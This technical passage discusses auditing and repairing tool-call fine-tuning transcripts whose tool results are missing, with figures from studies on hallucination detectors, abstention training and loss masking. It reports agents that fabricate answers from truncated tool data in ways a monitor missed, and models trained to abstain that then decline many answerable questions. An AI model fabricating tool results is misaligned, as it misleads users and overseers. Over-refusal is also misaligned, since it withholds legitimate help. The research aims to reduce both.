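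**A script can match every call to a result.** In OpenAI's message format, each call has an identifier that the tool's message repeats, as a developer's example in the forum thread *Finetuning with tool calls and tool responses* shows. The script can list calls without results, results without calls, and duplicate identifiers. It should check the structured messages, because the rendered text may omit information. In the multiplication example, the tool's message included the tool's name, but Qwen3's template printed only the value. The script should then confirm that each matched pair appears in the decoded tokens. An empty or truncated result still counts as a match, so the script should list those separately.

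Code can check each factual claim against the remaining text by extracting numbers, dates, names and identifiers from the answer and searching for them in the tokens before it. This catches a "37" that came from a deleted result, and it takes little computation. But a value may be absent because the writer calculated it, as with the 27 units left after an order, or present by coincidence, such as a 37 in a street address. A person or a model-based checker has to settle these cases.

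Evidence from running agents supports starting with checks in code. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested a monitor on agents whose simulated tools failed or returned incomplete data. Comparing answers with tool outputs in code worked, but relying on a single judgement by a language model did not. The monitor missed most fabrications built on truncated data, because they agreed with what the agent had received. The same problem occurs in training data. If a tool returned the first 20 of 90 orders and the writer reported that there were 20, every value in the answer would match the tool's output.

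### Scoring an answer with and without its result

Sometimes the original result survives in a log even though the training example lacks it. A developer can then measure how much the answer depends on it. Let $v$ be the value in the answer, $c$ the context in the training example and $o$ the recovered result. The developer runs the model twice over the recorded text, once with the result in place and once without, and compares the log-probabilities of the value:

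$$\Delta = \log p_\theta(v \mid c, o) - \log p_\theta(v \mid c)$$

These are the same token scores that make up the training loss, so the test needs no new scoring method. If "37" has a log-probability of −0.05 with the result and −3.20 without it, then $\Delta = 3.15$ and $e^{3.15} \approx 23$. The value is about 23 times more likely when the model can read the result, with a probability of 95% instead of 4%. If the model's probabilities match the data, the average of $\Delta$ over many transcripts equals the information $I(y; o \mid c)$ that deleting the result removes.

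The developer should score the value alone, because averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the effect. In an answer of 12 tokens where only "37" changes, the average difference per token is 0.26. The developer should also score only the first appearance of the value, since the model can copy later ones from it.

| Log-probability with the result | Without it | Times likelier with the result | Possible explanation |
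|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −3.20 | 23 | The value depends on the result |
| −0.05 | −0.69 | 1.9 | The value is easy to guess |
| −0.05 | −0.06 | 1.01 | The model has memorised the value, or another part of the context gives it |
| −3.10 | −3.20 | 1.1 | The value came from somewhere else |

The second row is the K-417 example, where the model gives 37 a probability of 50% without the result, so the ratio stays below 2. The ratio is also low for yes-or-no answers, zeros and common statuses such as "in stock". A developer who treats a low ratio as proof that an example is safe would therefore approve the examples in which guessing most often succeeds.

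Memorisation also lowers the ratio. A model that has trained on the transcripts may have memorised that 37 goes with this order number, so the developer should run the test on a copy that has not trained on them. If the value is a stable public fact, such as a capital city that a search tool returned, a low ratio may be correct, because the model's own knowledge supports the answer. The test can't distinguish that case from a memorised stock level.

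A high ratio can also mislead. Suppose the context lists twelve monthly sales figures and the missing result was their total. A model that is poor at addition will assign the total a much higher probability when the result is present, even though the context without it still contains the figures needed to calculate the total. The test comes from the loss formula, not from a published trial on tool transcripts, so there is no established threshold and developers have to set their own using examples they have checked by hand.

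### Automatic claim checkers

When the original result no longer exists, a checker has to judge the answer against the remaining context alone. ToolHACE, the dataset that Ivanov and colleagues built to test such checkers, has 48,741 examples, 11,606 of them in its test set. Each has one of five labels:

- **Correct:** the answer agrees with the tool result and covers the request.
- **Answer mismatch:** the answer states a value that the result contradicts.
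- **Overgeneration:** the answer adds content that the result does not support.
- **Missing tool:** the answer claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a table.
- **Undergeneration:** the answer leaves out something the user needed from the result.

Overgeneration most closely resembles an answer whose evidence is gone, and Ivanov and colleagues produced it in part by deleting fields from a result. They did not test results that were missing entirely, but the matching step finds those without a checker.

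They scored detectors on two tasks: deciding whether an answer has an error, and marking the exact words that are wrong. The measure was F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector finds most errors and raises few false alarms. The table shows averages over the categories.

| Detector | Training data | Marking the words | Judging the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 |
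| ModernBERT-base | ToolHACE | 65.5 | 94.6 |
| Kimi 2.6 | none, prompt only | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | none, prompt only | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Glaive (tool dialogues) | 47.3 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth (answers based on documents) | 44.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | PsiloQA (general questions) | 44.0 | 55.7 |
| ModernBERT-large | PsiloQA (general questions) | 4.9 | 29.9 |

The top score is 79.28 in the paper's text and 78.95 in its table of results. According to the text, adding worked examples to the prompt also sharply reduced the scores for marking words, but in the table those scores moved by two points or less. This second mismatch matters more to anyone writing a prompt for a checker.

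Ivanov and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in structure and types of error. A tool result is usually a set of named fields, and the error may be a single wrong value in one of them. The detector trained on RAGTruth scored 22.1 at marking contradicted values, while the same model trained on ToolHACE scored 71.8. For unsupported additions, the scores were 54.8 and 83.5. Some error categories were also new to the detectors. For example, HAD, another general dataset in the comparison, has no label for actions that no tool can perform.

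But the absence of tools can't be the whole explanation. The Glaive examples are tool dialogues that Ivanov and colleagues corrupted with the same procedure, and a detector trained on them still scored only 47.3. The two PsiloQA rows show that the choice of model also mattered.

The high scores after training on ToolHACE probably overstate how well the detectors would work on a developer's own transcripts. The test examples came from the same process as the training examples, whereas a developer's transcripts will have different tools and errors. In an early version, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a question that began "Would you like", so a detector could label them from that phrase alone. Ivanov and colleagues removed that clue and another based on answer length, but they acknowledge that others may remain.

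A checker can also be given too little of the evidence. When Ivanov and colleagues used language models to label real answers from small models, they cut each tool output to 2,500 characters first, so any claim that relied on later text would have looked unsupported. A developer who uses a checker in an audit should give it the full decoded context up to the answer, and nothing the model won't have in training.

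### A worked audit of 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 transcripts, and 80 of them contain an unsupported value, though the developer doesn't know this. The matching script finds 30 in which a call has no result but an answer follows, and a reviewer confirms all 30. The other 970, including the remaining 50 with unsupported values, go to an automatic checker.

The checker catches 90% of faulty transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It therefore flags 45 of the 50 faulty transcripts and 46 of the 920 sound ones, so about half of its 91 flags are false alarms. Adding the 30 transcripts from the script brings the total flagged to 121, about 50% more than the 80 that are actually faulty.

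The same checker would look much better on a benchmark such as ToolHACE's test set, where 55% of the examples contain an error. If half of all transcripts were faulty, about 95% of the checker's flags would be right. In the audit only 49% are, because sound transcripts outnumber faulty ones by 18 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags. A developer therefore can't tell from a published F1 score how many flags to believe.

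If the developer knows the error rates, they can correct the count. With $F$ flags among $N$ transcripts, a detection rate $s$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the estimated number of faulty transcripts is

$$\frac{F - fN}{s - f} = \frac{91 - 0.05 \times 970}{0.90 - 0.05} = 50$$

The estimate is very sensitive to $f$, which the developer has to measure on a hand-checked sample of their own transcripts. Here is what the same 91 flags would imply at other false-alarm rates, if the detection rate stays at 90%:

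| False-alarm rate | Estimated faults among the 970 | Total with the 30 from the script |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81 | 111 |
| 5% | 50 | 80 |
| 8% | 16 | 46 |

Hand-checking a sample of 100 sound transcripts could easily fail to distinguish these rates, because the sample would contain only about two, five or eight false alarms. Reading the flagged transcripts is a better use of time, and the developer needs to do it anyway before repairing or deleting any. A careful reader of all 91 would confirm 45.

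The five missed faults are among the 879 transcripts that the checker passed. In a random sample of 200 of these, a reader would expect to find about one. One fault in 200 suggests about four in the 879, which brings the estimated total to 30 + 45 + 4 = 79. But one fault is weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval includes as many as 24 missed faults. To narrow that range, the developer would have to read more of the transcripts that passed.

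## Repairing or removing examples that lack their evidence

After an audit finds the transcripts whose answers lack support, the developer must decide what to do with each one. The K-417 transcript lost its tool result but kept the answer "37 units". The developer has six options for it, and each leaves different text for the model to learn from.

| Repair | K-417 transcript after the repair |
|---|---|
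| Restore the original result | The call, the recorded 37, and the answer "37 units" |
| Run the call again | The call, a new result such as 12, and a new answer |
| Rewrite the answer | The call, an error message, and a statement that the stock level is unknown |
| Mask the dependent words | The call and the old answer, with the claim about quantity no longer a target |
| Cut the transcript | The question and the call |
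| Drop the example | Nothing |

### Restoring the result or running the call again

If a log still holds the original result, restoring it is the best repair, because the writer of the answer had read that result and the answer needs no change. The developer should restore only what the writer saw. If the harness passed on only the first 20 of 90 orders and the answer discusses 20, inserting all 90 would create a new mismatch. The restored text also makes the example longer, so a length limit may remove the result again. The developer should therefore re-check the repaired example in the form the trainer will receive.

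If the result is gone, the developer can run the call again, but the stock may have changed. If the old answer reported 37 units and the tool now returns 12, placing 12 in front of that answer would be worse than leaving the gap, because the model would learn to read one number and report another. The developer has to regenerate the answer and anything later that depends on it. For example, the old answer may have told the user that an order of 20 could ship today. With only 12 units in stock, that is no longer true, and the user's cheerful reply no longer makes sense. Ending the transcript after the new answer is often simplest.

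If the warehouse database keeps its history, the developer can instead ask for the level on the original date and keep the old answer. Either way, only calls that read data are safe to repeat, because repeating a call that places an order would place a second order.

### Masking, cutting and dropping

Setting the loss mask to 0 for "37" in "There are 37 units" stops training from rewarding that number. But "There are" and "units" are still targets, so the model still learns to start stating a quantity after a call with no result, and it then has to supply a number. The mask should therefore cover the whole claim and any later sentence that relies on it, such as "so no reorder is needed". Masking makes the most sense for a long answer in which one claim out of thirty lacks support.

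Cutting the transcript after the call still teaches the model to call `get_stock` with the right code. The marker that ends the model's turn should stay among the training targets so that the model also learns to stop there. But cutting discards everything after the call, which in a long transcript may include many well-supported steps.

Dropping the example is the easiest option, because nobody has to decide which words depend on the missing result, but it also discards the good tool call. Length limits damage long transcripts and timeouts affect slow tools, so a developer who drops every faulty example leaves the model with less practice on those tasks in particular.

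All of these fixes remove a bad lesson without teaching the model what to do when a result is missing. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this point in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*. If the loss has no term for contexts that lack supporting evidence, two models that behave identically when the evidence is present have the same loss, however differently they behave when it is missing. Their experiments used questions with retrieved documents, not tool transcripts. They fine-tuned models from three families only on answers that the documents supported, and all three then answered every test question whose supporting documents were missing. So clean data alone may not stop a model from guessing.

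### Rewriting the answer

A rewritten answer shows the model what to say when a result is missing. For K-417 it could be "The stock lookup returned no result, so I can't confirm how many units there are." The wording has to match what the context shows. If the new answer blames a timeout that the context doesn't mention, the developer has only replaced the invented number with an invented timeout. When a call fails, a working harness returns some message, such as an error code or an empty field. The developer should insert that message before the rewritten answer, as masked context. Otherwise the model learns to admit the missing result in a context it will rarely see in use.

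If the model could still look the answer up, the target should be a tool call, not an admission of ignorance. For example, if an export removed both the call and the result, so that "37 units" directly follows the question, the target should be the call to `get_stock`, and the training example can end there. If the context shows one failed call, the target might be a single retry, followed by an admission of ignorance if the retry fails too.

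The repaired example could also give a hedged answer. *GRACE* (2026), which trains models to answer from retrieved text, allows a tentative answer with a clear disclaimer when the evidence is inadequate. This may suit a question about history, where the model's own knowledge is useful, but not K-417, because "probably about 37, but I couldn't check" would still train the model to give an unsupported number.

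### Dropping compared with rewriting

Suppose that 1,000 training examples have no tool result in the context. In 900 of them the answer gives a value anyway, and in 100 it states that the result is missing. An ideal learner, which reproduces the proportions in its data, would state that the result is missing 10% of the time. An audit then finds 800 of the 900 faulty examples.

If the developer drops those 800, 100 examples that state a value and 100 that admit the gap remain, so the learner admits it 50% of the time. If the developer rewrites them, 900 of the 1,000 examples admit the gap, and the learner does so 90% of the time. With $V$ examples that state a value, $A$ that admit the gap and $k$ repaired, the rates of admission are

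$$\text{dropping: } \frac{A}{A + V - k} \qquad\qquad \text{rewriting: } \frac{A + k}{A + V}$$

| Faulty examples found, out of 900 | Admits the gap after dropping | Admits the gap after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 450 | 18% | 55% |
| 800 | 50% | 90% |
| 889 | 90% | 99% |
| 900 | 100% | 100% |

Dropping examples works well only if the audit finds nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose 900 examples contain a value the model never saw, and another 100 contain a note that the result is missing. For the model to report a missing result 90% of the time, the developer has to find and drop 889 of the 900, or find and rewrite 800. The difference is larger if no example contains such a note at first, which is likely when the original writers could all read their results. Dropping 800 of the 900 then leaves 100 examples that all contain a value, and the model never reports a missing result.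 Rewriting 800 brings the rate to 89%.

This arithmetic assumes that the 1,000 contexts look alike to the model, that each example counts equally, and that the model fits the proportions exactly, with no influence from earlier training. A real model retains some behavior from earlier training, and 200 examples will change that behavior less than 1,000 would. The rates also assume that the software samples from the model's probabilities. If it always picks the most likely reply instead, a 90% chance of admitting the gap becomes 100%, and a 10% chance becomes zero.

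Rewriting can do harm when the checker flags a sound transcript. In the earlier audit of 1,000 transcripts, the automatic checker flagged 91, of which 46 were sound. If the developer rewrote all 91 without reading them, the model in 46 of the 920 sound transcripts would deny having a result that is in its context. An ideal learner trained on them would then deny about 5% of the results it received. Dropping those 46 instead would waste some good data but teach the model nothing false. It is therefore reasonable to rewrite transcripts whose faults a person or a reliable script has confirmed, and to drop the doubtful ones.

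Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental comparison in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using general questions without tools. For four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected the tendency to decline unanswerable questions, and selected 2.5% of the data. One selected example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the recorded answer was a bluff. They then retrained each model with the selected examples deleted, counted twice, or given new responses.

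Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with admissions of ignorance consistently made the models decline more unanswerable questions. Deletion may have done little because removing a small part of a large pool of confident answers barely changes their share of the data. It might do more if a developer removed nearly all of the unsupported answers.

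### Experiments on relabelled examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that it matters which examples get the new label. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions without tools or documents. A question counted as unfamiliar if the original model got more than 6 of 12 attempts wrong. One training set gave the correct answer to every question. Another replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". A control set had the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity.

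The model trained only on correct answers made more errors as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained with the unfamiliar questions relabelled increasingly said "I don't know" instead. The control model's replies didn't vary with familiarity, even though it had seen just as many "I don't know" answers in training. This suggests that admissions in tool transcripts belong where the result is missing, and that spreading them throughout the dataset would not help.

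In another test, which used multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were all B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model drifted towards B and C regardless of the right answer. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess", meaning the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest loss over all the unfamiliar examples. The loss derivation predicts the same behaviour for missing tool results.

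They also point out that long answers are harder to relabel, because the new version has to leave out what the model doesn't know and keep the rest, and writing that version by hand is expensive. A tool transcript makes this easier, since the remaining results show which claims still have support. Li and colleagues' HALT method edits answers this way, removing incorrect fragments or inserting markers of uncertainty.

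Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, applied relabelling to tool transcripts. Their method, Relign, lets the model switch to another tool or ask the user for missing details, as well as make the usual calls. They took 10,000 transcripts from ToolBench, a public collection, and left 4,000 unchanged. In 3,000 they replaced the right tool with an unsuitable one, and in another 3,000 they removed details that the call needed. They used the altered transcripts to train the model to switch tools or ask the user.

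The second stage, after this fine-tuning, was preference training. The model produced several possible next steps for each task, and GPT-4o sorted them into correct calls, deferrals and hallucinated calls. Training then made the model prefer a correct call to a deferral, and a deferral to a hallucinated call. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Hallucinated calls | Tasks passed without relying on a hallucinated call | Calls per task |
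|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool transcripts | 50.8% | 65.3% | 2.2 |
| With altered transcripts | 23.4% | 69.6% | 1.7 |
| With preference training as well | 14.6% | 77.2% | 1.5 |

Increasing the number of ordinary transcripts from 1,000 to 5,000 improved the pass rate but did not reduce hallucinated calls. Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary transcripts include too few tasks that can't be completed. Dropping examples has a similar limit, since a dataset with only successful lookups doesn't show the model a failed one.

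These figures measure unsuitable or invented tools, repeated calls and made-up arguments, not invented results. The test tasks were altered in the same ways as the training data, and GPT-4o both helped build the preference data and judged the final model. Relign is good evidence that a model can learn to defer before a call, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether the same method works after a call has failed.

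### Over-refusal and paired examples

A model that learns to say when a tool result is missing may start saying so even when the result is in its context. An ideal learner would distinguish a context containing 37 from one containing an error message, but real models generalise from imperfect clues. If every failed lookup in the training data involves `get_stock`, for example, the model may associate that tool with refusal.

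Training a model to abstain can make it decline many questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that an earlier project, Trust-Align, had fine-tuned to abstain. On 1,000 questions, some answerable from documents or the model's own knowledge and some not, fine-tuning raised correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3% for the smaller model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for the larger one. But the two models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by more than half. The Trust-Align developers had designed their method for a different task, so this result mainly shows how badly a habit of abstaining can carry over to new conditions.

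Li and colleagues found a way to avoid the problem in their own setting. They trained on three versions of each question: one with the documents that support the answer, one with misleading documents added, and one with only the misleading documents. The loss adds up the three cases:

$$L = \ell(g \mid q, C^{+}) + \ell(g \mid q, C^{\pm}) + 0.5\,\ell(a_0 \mid q, C^{0})$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a whole target, $q$ is the question, $g$ is the correct answer and $a_0$ is the reply "Insufficient information." $C^{+}$, $C^{\pm}$ and $C^{0}$ are the three contexts, in the order just given. Since the question stays the same, the model can't base its refusals on the question's wording. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on held-out questions from four datasets.

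| Training data | Answers given without support | Correct answers with support |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answers only | 100% | 66.13% |
| Refusals only | 0% | 0% |
| Supported answers, plus refusals on another question's documents | 66.58% | 65.62% |
| Supported answers, plus refusals on matched documents | 0% | 66.13% |

The third row shows the limits of adding some generic refusals to a dataset. The model learned to refuse in some cases, but it still answered two-thirds of the questions it should have declined. It answered 99% of such questions on one dataset of simple trivia, where it was most likely to remember an answer. Matched refusals removed the problem with little or no loss of accuracy. A paired analysis estimated the change at −0.58 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.84 to 0.67.

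For K-417, the developer would keep one copy of the transcript with the 37 and its answer, and make a second with the harness's error message and an answer admitting that there is no result. A third copy could include a real result for a different product, K-418, and none for K-417. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) shows why the third copy is useful. Small models prompted to abstain if they lacked evidence answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and dataset, when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer.

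Incomplete evidence remains a problem even with matched training. When Li and colleagues kept only one of the several documents a question required, their model answered 83.07% of the time. *AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise found that post-training improved abstention overall but not on questions with underspecified context. A tool result with a missing field, or one that stops after the first 20 orders, is similar. A developer who wants the model to notice partial results will probably need to include pairs with parts of the result removed.

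Pairs also have to be accurate. In *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer chip designers' questions from company documents. In 10% or 20% of the training examples, they removed the passages that came from the source document and set the answer to "I don't know". The table shows the number of these replies on 100 test questions with the source passages removed and on 100 with ordinary retrieval.

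| Model | "I don't know" with source removed | "I don't know" with ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 0 | 0 |
| With 10% missing-source examples | 64 | 8 |
| With 20% missing-source examples | 70 | 12 |

Doubling the number of refusals added six correct admissions and four probable over-refusals. Shi and colleagues note that other retrieved passages may still have contained the answer after they removed the source document. If that also happened in the training examples, some of them taught the model to say "I don't know" when the answer was in the retrieved passages, which would explain part of the over-refusal. A developer who removes a stock result should therefore search the rest of the transcript for the same quantity.

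To measure over-refusal, the developer can run the same held-out tasks with and without the result, before and after the repair, and report separately how often the model states a value without a result and how often it declines when it has one. A single combined score can mislead because, on a test set with equal numbers of each case, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 score of 67 for detecting missing evidence. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) also checks whether the new model still answers the questions that the original model answered correctly.

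### Leaving evidence out on purpose

Some developers deliberately train on answers without their evidence. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions about a fixed set of documents. Some training examples included the document with the answer alongside four irrelevant ones. The rest included only irrelevant documents, but the target was still the full answer. They wrote that these examples were meant to compel the model to memorise answers.

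Leaving the right document out of some training examples looks like the fault in the K-417 transcript, but it can help. Depending on the dataset, the best results came with the right document present in 40%, 60% or 100% of the training examples, so on at least one dataset leaving it out brought no benefit. In this comparison, the right document was always present at test time, so the experiment measured how well the model answers with its evidence, not what it does without it.

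The same work also shows a risk in leaving documents out of training entirely. Zhang, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers alone. Giving that model retrieved documents at test time lowered its accuracy on four of the five datasets. On questions about Hugging Face's programming interfaces, accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. The model had probably learned to answer from memory and had little practice in using documents.

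The practice is sound when the answers are stable, every user is allowed to see them, and the model will work with the same documents after training. For example, a model can memorise the arguments that a published software function accepts. Its answer is then supported by its own knowledge, and may still be correct if the search tool misses the right page. RAFT aims for correct answers without evidence, which *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) treats as a separate category called "gold leak".

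More recent versions differ in what they teach the model to do when the document is missing. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) leaves the source passage out of 30% of its examples, but instructs the target-writing model to say when the documents don't settle the question. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) keeps the same target explanation whatever passages its search returns, and acknowledges that this supervision "is not matched to the context".

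A live value such as the stock of K-417 fails the stability test. A model trained this way would learn to give the memorised number without a successful lookup, so when a call failed, it would give the user an outdated value that they had no reason to doubt.

Private values fail for a different reason, which is that access controls can't remove what the model has memorised. Shi and colleagues' assistant used such controls to keep restricted documents out of a user's context. After fine-tuning on answers, the model's replies without the source document were slightly closer to the reference answers, with a similarity score of 76.6, up from 74.9. This is weak evidence of memorisation, but Shi and colleagues still recommend limiting this kind of training to non-sensitive data, or keeping separate models for groups of users with different permissions.

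## Choosing which tokens to train on

Even when a transcript contains all the evidence for its answers, the developer has to decide whether to train on its tool results. Versions one and two of the stock lookup differ only in this setting. Developers normally mask the results, and one common reason is that a model trained on results may learn to invent them. Several projects from 2026 train on results anyway and report better agents. The experiments on both sides measure how many tasks or questions a model gets right, so they provide little evidence about whether training on results leads a model to invent them.

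### The usual rule and its reason

The usual rule is to train only on the tokens that the model will have to write in use. Verma warns that a web agent trained on tool results could invent a confirmation screen for an order it never placed. The loss would keep falling smoothly meanwhile, so a developer who watches only the loss would not notice the problem. The handbook presents the rule as practical guidance and gives no experiment comparing training with and without tool results as targets.

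The warning is plausible, because version two trains the model to produce believable stock levels. But a user will see an invented stock level only if the harness lets the model write in the place where the tool's result belongs.

However, the call largely determines some parts of a result, such as the field names in the reply, the error message for a missing file, and the listing of a folder in which the agent has just created two files. The argument for training on results depends on these tokens, because predicting them requires a model to work out what its own action did.

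### Early formats that put results in the model's own text

Some of the first tool-using models were trained on tool results because their format had no separate place for them. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, has calculator notes such as `<<48/2=24>>` inside its written solutions. Cobbe and colleagues computed the loss over all training tokens, so the 24 was a target. At test time, when the model wrote an equals sign inside a note, their software inserted the calculator's output in place of the model's own answer. The 24 follows from the expression before it, so the context contained what the model needed to predict it, even if a small model was poor at division.

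*Toolformer* (Schick and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to several tools, including a search engine and a calendar. It inserted calls and their results into ordinary text, then fine-tuned a model on that text with the standard language-modelling loss, so the results were again training targets. When the fine-tuned model was used, it wrote a call followed by an arrow, and the software stopped it there, ran the tool and inserted the result.

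Schick and colleagues also filtered the data with a test similar to scoring an answer with and without its result. They kept a call only if the call and its result together made the following text easier to predict, by a set margin, than either no call or a call without its result. The text after each remaining call could therefore draw on a result that was present and useful.

In both formats, only the software's interruption kept the model from writing the tool's output. If the interruption failed, the model would continue with a result of its own, as it had done at every such position in training.

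### Search-R1's masking experiment

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the mask in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts. Each model answered questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model wrote a query between two search markers. At the closing marker, the software stopped the model, fetched three passages, inserted them between another pair of markers and let the model continue. Each attempt allowed up to four actions and earned a reward only if the final answer matched the reference answer exactly.

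The loss differs from the fine-tuning loss in one factor. Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it is

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i m_i\,A_i\,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The new factor $A_i$, called the advantage, measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected, and is negative if it turned out worse. Training raises the probability of the attempt's tokens when $A_i$ is positive and lowers it when $A_i$ is negative.

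A negative advantage makes sense for a badly worded query, because the model could have written a better one, but not for a passage that the search engine returned. Without the mask, a failed attempt would lower the probability of the passage even if it was accurate, and a lucky success would raise the probability of an irrelevant one. The mathematics behind this kind of training also relies on the assumption that the model itself produced the tokens being trained on, which is false for retrieved text.

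Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models with and without the mask. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

| Dataset | 7B, results masked | 7B, results in the loss | 3B, results masked | 3B, results in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48.0 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 |
| TriviaQA | 63.8 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 48.4 |
| PopQA | 45.7 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
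| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| Musique | 19.6 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Average | 43.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 26.2 |

The mask raised the average by 8.8 points for the 7B model and 4.1 for the 3B model. Jin and colleagues call the benefit consistent, but the 3B model did slightly better without the mask on Musique and Bamboogle. A standard pipeline that retrieved passages once and had the model answer from them, without reinforcement learning, averaged 30.4 at 7B and 27.0 at 3B. The 3B model trained without the mask averaged a little less than that pipeline.

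The scores have no error bars. Training was also less stable without the mask, and when a run diverged, Jin and colleagues went back to its last stable checkpoint. Part of the gap may therefore come from unstable training rather than from what the model learned about passages.

This is good evidence for masking results in this kind of loss, but not evidence about fabrication, because exact match scores only the final answer. A model could make up a passage, answer correctly from memory and get full marks, or misread a real passage and get none. The software also stopped the model at every closing search marker, so the model could not write the passage itself after a well-formed query.

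### Training on terminal output

Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 transcripts of an agent working at a command line. They trained one copy of each model on only the agent's tokens, setting the weight $\lambda$ on results to 0, and another on the terminal's output as well, with $\lambda = 1$. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other tasks, with results masked for both.

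They tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with 16 attempts at each. In the table, pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16 is the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and stage | pass@1, results masked | pass@1, results trained on | pass@16, results masked | pass@16, results trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
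| 4B after fine-tuning | 4.5% | 4.4% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 5.6% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8B after fine-tuning | 9.2% | 7.9% | 24.7% | 22.5% |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 12.3% | 11.0% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as similar after fine-tuning. That is true of the smaller model, but the larger one lost 1.3 points of pass@1. One possible reason is that the loss is divided by the weighted number of targets. Results make up about 45% of the text, so setting $\lambda$ to 1 cuts the agent's own tokens to about 55% of the loss.

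After reinforcement learning, the smaller model that had trained on results did better at every number of attempts. The larger one did worse on a single attempt but better over many. With 89 tasks, the difference between 27.0% and 23.6% is only three tasks. The published standard errors, between 0.4 and 1.4 points, cover variation between repeated attempts but not the variation from training each model again.

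Intermediate weights gave the same pattern at 8B. As $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after reinforcement learning rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.4% and then 11.0%. The models trained on results kept more variety in the later parts of their commands, where the options and file paths go. One task was to start a virtual machine that needed more than the default 128 MB of memory. Only the model trained on results and then with reinforcement learning found a setting that worked, by trying one value after another.

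That variety helps an agent that can try sixteen times and has a test that shows which attempt worked, but it is of little use to a stock assistant that has one chance to pass the right product code. The stronger evidence for a general benefit comes from 225 code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training data. On those tasks, training on results raised pass@1 after reinforcement learning from 9.7% to 13.9% for the 4B model and from 12.7% to 14.2% for the 8B model.

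Zhang and colleagues ran two control experiments that are relevant to damaged transcripts. When they paired commands with results from other transcripts, the 8B model's pass@1 after fine-tuning fell from 7.9% to 3.7%, and the model repeated the same command after an error 76% of the time. When they replaced the results with unrelated server logs, pass@1 stayed at 7.9%. Each transcript is a single sequence, so both changes presumably altered the context as well as the targets. If so, the second model learned from commands whose real evidence was missing, and its pass@1 did not reveal the problem. Plausible results from the wrong call did more damage than obviously irrelevant ones, which is a reason to take mismatched call identifiers seriously.

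### Predicting results during reinforcement learning

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, moved the prediction of results into reinforcement learning itself. Their starting problem was a shortage of signal. In their setup, often fewer than 15% of an 8B model's attempts solved the task, and a failed attempt teaches little through its reward. But every attempt contains real terminal output, so they added a second term to the loss:

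$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O'} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

$O$ is the set of positions that hold text returned to the agent. $O'$ leaves out the harness's standard warnings about badly formatted calls, because the model memorised those within about 60 steps. The first term still applies only to the agent's own tokens.

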